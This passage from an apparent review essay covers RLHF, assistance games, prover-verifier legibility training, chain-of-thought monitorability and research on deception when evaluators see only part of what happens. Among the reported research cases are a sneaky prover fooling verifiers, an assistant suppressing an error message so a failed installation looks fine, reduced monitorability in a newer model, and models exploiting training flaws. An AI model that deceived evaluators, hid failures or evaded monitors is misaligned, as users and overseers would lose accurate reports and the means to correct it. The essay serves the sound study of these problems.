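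Christiano and colleagues also say that their method could be seen as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person may only state preferences, without saying that the method came from that game. The link to Russell's concerns is more direct, because they cite his 2016 article among works that raise concerns about systems whose objectives differ from people's. Jeon and colleagues' unified formula shows what the methods have in common, but it doesn't explain how RLHF began, because it came three years after Christiano and colleagues' paper.

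In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them. The system practised, collected comparisons and updated its reward model at the same time. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, without seeing the true reward. It did less well on Atari games, and with human feedback it never got past the first level of one of them. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

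### What RLHF kept, and what it left out

RLHF kept the idea of inferring a reward function from the choices of a noisily rational person. Christiano and colleagues added the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, to allow for someone who isn't paying attention. With this assumption, a person would choose an output that is 10 points worse about once in 20 comparisons, instead of about once in 22,000.

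The person's role changed more. In an assistance game, the person works on the task with the robot and may teach it. In RLHF, an annotator judges outputs without taking part in the task, and often isn't the person who will use the system. Laidlaw and colleagues object that annotators can be fooled into approving unhelpful outputs, which gives the system an incentive to deceive them. In an assistance game, both players receive the person's true reward, so the robot gains nothing by merely appearing to help.

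RLHF also makes little use of uncertainty when the system acts. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and used their average as the reward. If two models score an output 10 and −8, the average is 1, the same as if both had scored it 1. The system treats the two cases alike, although checking with someone would be sensible in the first. A player in an assistance game also maximises an average, but its plan accounts for the chance to learn more before it commits.

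Christiano and colleagues kept a simple version of asking questions for information by showing people the clips on which the reward models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random, and they left estimating the value of each answer to later research. These questions improve the reward model during training, whereas a user may need the system to ask a clarifying question about the current task. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages language models from asking such questions because it rewards them for single answers that people rate highly.

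The timing of feedback also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, for example, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the ball in play endlessly. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models in use, which reflect the preferences people had when developers collected the training data and don't update when those preferences change.

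Some feedback no longer comes from people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists AI feedback and automatic task checkers among the sources of preference labels. A program that checks whether an answer is correct may provide a good training signal, but fitting a model to its results isn't inference about what a person wants. The person's wishes affect the training earlier, when someone decides what the program should check.

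### Helping to build a house

Researchers had solved assistance games only for small problems, usually with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the approach could work on a larger scale in a version of the video game Minecraft, where a person and an assistant build a house together. Only the person can see the plan of the house.

The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block. The players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They share a reward, gaining 1 point for each correct block placed or broken and losing 1 point for each mistake. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Some kinds of help, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the goal, while others, such as adding the final decorations, require a lot.

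The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, but it barely helped. If the assistant is 70% sure that a position should contain stone, placing stone there gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If it is 30% sure, placing stone loses 0.4 points on average. Most guesses are wrong early in training, so the assistant learns to build almost nothing and never learns to guess better.

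Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this reward could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building. Even with a further adjustment to the training, the assistant built only 7% of the house.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Russell cited in the argument about off switches. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

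- how promising each of the assistant's possible actions is
- how much reward the players can expect from now on
- the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next

The assistant looks ahead using its predictions about what the person will do and which house they might want. It simulates an action, samples a likely response from the person, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses. It repeats this for many sequences of actions and favours those with the highest estimated reward. After each batch of games, the network trains on what actually happened, including the true plan of the house.

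With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house. The person made 158 placing and breaking actions instead of 200, and the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. The assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during the game.

### Which model of a person should the assistant learn with?

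An assistant that trains with a simulated person may be no help to a real one. The researchers therefore compared eight models of human players. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward. Three learned to imitate recordings of five people playing 18 games, and three combined this imitation with planning. The table compares four of the models with real people building alone:

| Player | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
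|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-based, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | 80% | 95% |

The PPO model, which approximates the noisily rational person that much of this research assumes, made the worst predictions and built far too efficiently. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind real people. Adding planning to imitation kept the predictions nearly as accurate and brought the speed close to that of real people. Models that combined the two also produced the best assistants, so Laidlaw and colleagues used one for the remaining tests.

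They compared the AssistanceZero assistant with two others, which they trained in ways that resemble language model training. One learned to predict what a person would do next, much as a coding tool completes a line of code. The other started from the first and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant, as in the supervised stage that usually comes before RLHF. The simulated person took 245 actions when working alone, and only four or five fewer with either of these two assistants. With the AssistanceZero assistant, the person took about 65 fewer actions, and the assistant built 26% of the house.

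The comparison leaves out RLHF itself. Laidlaw and colleagues say RLHF is hard to apply here because people would have to judge single actions, such as whether moving left is more helpful than moving up. The imitation assistant also had little data to learn from, since the expert had played in only half of the 18 recorded games. The results therefore show that an assistance game can work in a complex setting, but not that it works better than RLHF.

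In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert, in random order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on average, the AssistanceZero assistant's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05), although the test was one-sided, which makes that threshold easier to reach.

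Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others, though nobody had programmed it to treat a broken block as information about the rest of the wall.

### From houses to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train a language model in the same way. The two players' actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the assistant would have to succeed over a whole conversation without knowing the task in advance, it would have a reason to ask questions. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the user can't see, so the assistant would gain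 by fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

They haven't tested this proposal, but they expect it to reduce deception because fooling the simulated user wouldn't fool the judge, who knows the task. An assistant could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In Minecraft, a computer can check every block against the building plan, but few requests to a language model have such an exact answer.

Other researchers want to use inverse reinforcement learning to make a language model's objective easier to inspect. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue that current methods tie the reward too closely to the system being trained. In direct preference optimization, for example, developers adjust a language model to fit people's comparisons without building a separate reward model. If they later find a mistake or want to train a different model, they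 have no reward model to correct or reuse.

Malomgré and Simoens propose learning the reward from examples of expert behaviour before training any system on it. The basic idea is to find a scoring rule that maximises this difference:

average score of expert examples − average score of bad examples

People and automated testers would then look for situations where the scores are wrong, correct them, and check that the corrections hadn't caused new errors. For language models, the rule would score meaningful features of a text instead of the raw words, so that people could change one part at a time. The paper presents this as a plan and reports no experiments with language models.

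The proposal gives up part of the purpose of inverse reinforcement learning, because the new rule measures how closely a situation resembles the expert's examples instead of inferring a goal that would explain them. Malomgré and Simoens expect the scores to extend smoothly to new situations, but an excellent answer that no expert would have thought of might still get a low score.

### Are preferences the right target?

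All of these methods assume that a reward function can represent what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this assumption, along with the idea that a system is aligned if it satisfies people's preferences. Some of its objections concern the noisily rational model, because people depart from rational choice in systematic ways rather than at random. They are influenced by how a choice is worded, they dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they often settle for an option that is good enough.

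Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and sometimes can't rank two options at all. A person may be unable to say how many hours of saved work would make up for a broken family heirloom, but a reward function always implies an answer because it assigns each outcome a number. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they couldn't compare two clips, but left those responses out of the reward model's training data.

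Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that preferences change and depend on context, so it is unclear which preferences, or whose, a system should satisfy. They argue that a system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should have a say in setting them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* applies this argument to RLHF, reasoning that annotators who prefer one answer to another are judging whether it is a good answer of its kind, not revealing what the eventual user wants.

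*From Approximation to Emergence* calls the comparison model deliberately minimal and says that it doesn't assume human values are literally a single number. That defends the model as a way to summarise choices, but training a system to maximise the resulting score can still push it towards outputs for which the summary is wrong.

Another possible reply is that the mathematics allows the hidden goal to be something other than a personal preference. Laidlaw and colleagues let it be anything that defines the shared task, including a set of tests for a program. A designer could use the standards of a role as the hidden goal, and the assistant could infer them from people's judgements. This would answer part of the criticism, but people would still have to agree on the standards. Russell himself discusses the difficulty of combining different people's preferences, and Jeon and colleagues call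 it an open problem.

Researchers also disagree about what "value alignment" means. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023 and found that definitions varied widely and were often shallow or missing. Some researchers use the term to mean that a person's and a machine's objectives should match. McKinlay and colleagues trace this definition to the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Others use it to mean that a system's rules of conduct should fit people's values, or state only a broad aim.

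McKinlay and colleagues propose defining value alignment as an ongoing process in which people and machines express abstract values and put them into practice in different situations. This definition allows for changing values and conflicts between groups, which the assistance game in its original form does not. But researchers can use the game's narrower definition to prove results such as the off-switch theorem, while the process definition gives them no criterion for when a system has succeeded.

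## Does legibility carry over to systems that reason in text?

People can't watch a language model move as they can a robot, so they have to judge what it is doing from the text it produces and the results of any actions it takes. Researchers also use "legible" to describe text that is easy to follow. Some of these researchers worked on robots earlier, and the theory of assistance games has carried over directly to the question of what people can and can't see. But the methods for making text readable come mostly from fields other than robotics.

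### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call a solution legible if a reader can easily check whether it is right. They cite Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's 2013 paper in one sentence, as an example of what the word means in robotics, but their method comes from research on proof systems, in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover. Someone watching a robot's legible reach can work out its goal, whereas a legible solution lets the reader check the answer without necessarily showing how the model arrived at it.

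In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a language model on primary school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those of a less heavily trained model.

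To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues train two models in turn. The verifier, which is much smaller, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover writes solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including those that fooled it, and the process repeats.

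Suppose the prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier gives them scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which average 0. The two below the average lose 1 point each, whatever the prover's role. In the helpful role, the top solution earns 2 points if it is correct and loses 2 if it isn't, and in the sneaky role this is reversed. A correct solution that the verifier scores below average still loses a point, which pushes the helpful prover towards solutions that are easy to check.

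The sneaky prover resembles a robot that minimises its legibility score to mislead. But Dragan and Srinivasa's observer follows a fixed formula, so the same movement would mislead it every time, whereas the verifier learns from its mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. By the last round, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and more of the helpful prover's solutions were correct. This is the main evidence that a small verifier can substitute for a human reader. People also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors from round to round. That result is weaker because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, and they may have grown tired.

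Making solutions readable reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing budget. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. These results come from one set of fairly easy problems with known answers.

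Kim and Lee avoid most of the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another translate its solution into a form that a verifier can check. In their experiments, which used smaller models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model that had to do both. They didn't test the translations on people, and they note that the single model might have done better if it could have reasoned before writing its proof. The translator only has to give the same answer as the solver, so its text may be a good argument for that answer without describing how the solver found it.

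### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers invest in automated monitors that read these steps and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. Dragan co-wrote the paper, but its argument is about how language models compute, not robot motion.

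Most language models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they produce. A long calculation in which every step depends on the last doesn't fit into those layers, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do with long multiplication on paper. If a task is hard enough, the text is part of the computation. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, though they don't have to. Monitors have already caught models that wrote openly about exploiting flaws in their training.

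Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only results may no longer favour ordinary language, and new model designs may do more of the reasoning internally. Developers who try to improve the text by rewarding reasoning that looks good may also make it a less accurate guide to how the model reaches its decisions.

Developers who want to preserve readable reasoning need to measure it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score it from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The measure has only the word "legibility" in common with the research on robot motion, none of which the paper cites. These are some of its examples for a question in English about the longest side of a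 right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4:

| Written reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and works through to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| States only that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the full reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

Five models from 2025 averaged at least 97% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% for coverage on difficult problems that they had solved. Another language model assigned these scores, and Emmons and colleagues checked that model's scoring on examples that they had deliberately made worse. Dragan and her colleagues tested whether people could follow a robot's motion, but Emmons and colleagues didn't test whether people could follow the models' reasoning. They also advise developers not to train models to maximise the scores, since a model could then learn to score well without being any easier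 to monitor. Dragan and Srinivasa's robot, by contrast, plans its path to maximise a legibility score.

The high scores of 2025 may not hold for newer systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo quotes Astra's safety documentation as calling the decrease "substantial". OpenAI says that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. But it takes the trend seriously, and concludes that developers also need ways to check a model that don't depend on its chain of thought.

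Astra also uses a new design, the looped Transformer, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Both men had signed the 2025 position paper.

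### Why text is harder to trust than a reach

A reaching arm that misleads an observer about which bottle it will grasp wastes effort, but the observer soon sees which one the hand closes on. Researchers can score the observer's guess because they chose the robot's goal themselves.

A written explanation may never face a test like this. Suppose an assistant recommends a kettle and writes that it picked the cheapest one with good reviews. That may be true, or its training may have left it with a bias towards the brand. If it would write the same explanation in both cases, then by Bayes' rule the explanation gives the reader no evidence about which is true, however clear the text is. Seeing which kettle arrives doesn't help either, because it would be the same kettle in both cases.

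One of Emmons and colleagues' triangle examples shows that text can be clear but inaccurate. The model correctly works out a length of 5 in its text, then rejects this in favour of an invented rule that gives 2.92, but still answers 5. The text gets full marks on both scales because a reader can follow it and it includes all the necessary steps. Emmons and colleagues deliberately score it this way because they want to know whether a monitor could see the reasoning behind a correct answer. They don't try to measure whether the text reflects the model's internal process, because nobody can yet interpret that process well enough to compare the two.

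The difference is smaller on hard tasks, where the written steps do part of the job, as the movement of an arm does.

### When evaluators see only part of what happens

Training can produce misleading behaviour if the people giving feedback don't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, 2024) takes the noisily rational formula for comparisons from the earlier research and replaces the value of each outcome with its apparent value, which is the average over everything the person thinks may have happened, given what they saw.

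In one of the paper's examples, an assistant tries and fails to install software. Suppose the failure is worth −5 points to the user, who would recognise it from the error message. If the assistant suppresses the message, the user thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that nothing changed, which would be worth 0. The hidden failure then looks worth −1, and with β = 1 the user prefers it to the visible one 98% of the time, although the installation failed in both cases.

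Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the user had seen everything, so it trains the system to maximise apparent value. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the system's behaviour looks better than it is. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the system gives up some real value to make its behaviour look as good as it is. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, but a user who sees no messages thinks there is only a 50% chance that it worked, so it looks worth 3. Reading a long log that proves the success takes 1 point's worth of the user's time, and the result then looks worth 5. RLHF therefore trains the system to produce the log, which leaves the user 1 point worse off.

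Lang and colleagues prove that if a given situation always looks the same to the evaluator, any policy that RLHF settles on will show at least one of these faults unless it is as good as the best policy. Like the robot that seemed to trick people in the tea study, the system doesn't need to intend to deceive. The problem would disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about what they couldn't see, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. Designers who know what evaluators believe can correct for those beliefs. The feedback is then sometimes enough to identify the best policy, but it can also leave so much ambiguity that the system could still do very badly.

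An assistant in an assistance game gets no reward for appearances, but it may still have reasons to limit what the person sees, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024).

A robot may hide one piece of information to convey something more important. For example, a kitchen robot that can't speak might cover the oven's thermometer to warn a cook that the oven is faulty. A cook who knows this convention loses the temperature reading but learns about the fault, so the robot's policy as a whole doesn't simply leave them with less information. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that avoids interference when judged as a whole, even if individual actions within it hide something.

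The assistant may also hide information to find out what the person wants. If someone can see that one of two bottles leaks, they will take the other one, and the assistant learns nothing about which drink they prefer. If the assistant hides the leak, their choice shows their taste. The assistant no longer has this reason to hide information if people can tell it what they prefer.

Finally, a noisily rational person may make worse choices when they know more. Suppose the left-hand bottle is better than the right-hand one by either 2 points or 10, with equal probability. With β = 1, a person who knows the difference picks the left-hand bottle 88% of the time when it is 2 and almost always when it is 10, and averages 5.88 points more than if they always took the right-hand bottle. A person who knows only that the average difference is 6 picks the left-hand bottle 99.8% of the time and averages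 5.99 points more. The left-hand bottle is better in both cases, so knowing the exact difference can't help the person choose and only makes mistakes more likely.

Emmons and colleagues call this behaviour interference instead of deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities to what is happening, though with less certainty. Users of a language model rarely know its policy that well. In the paper's small experimental model, assistants with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere, but neither this model nor the paper's proofs show how often a real assistant would face such a choice.
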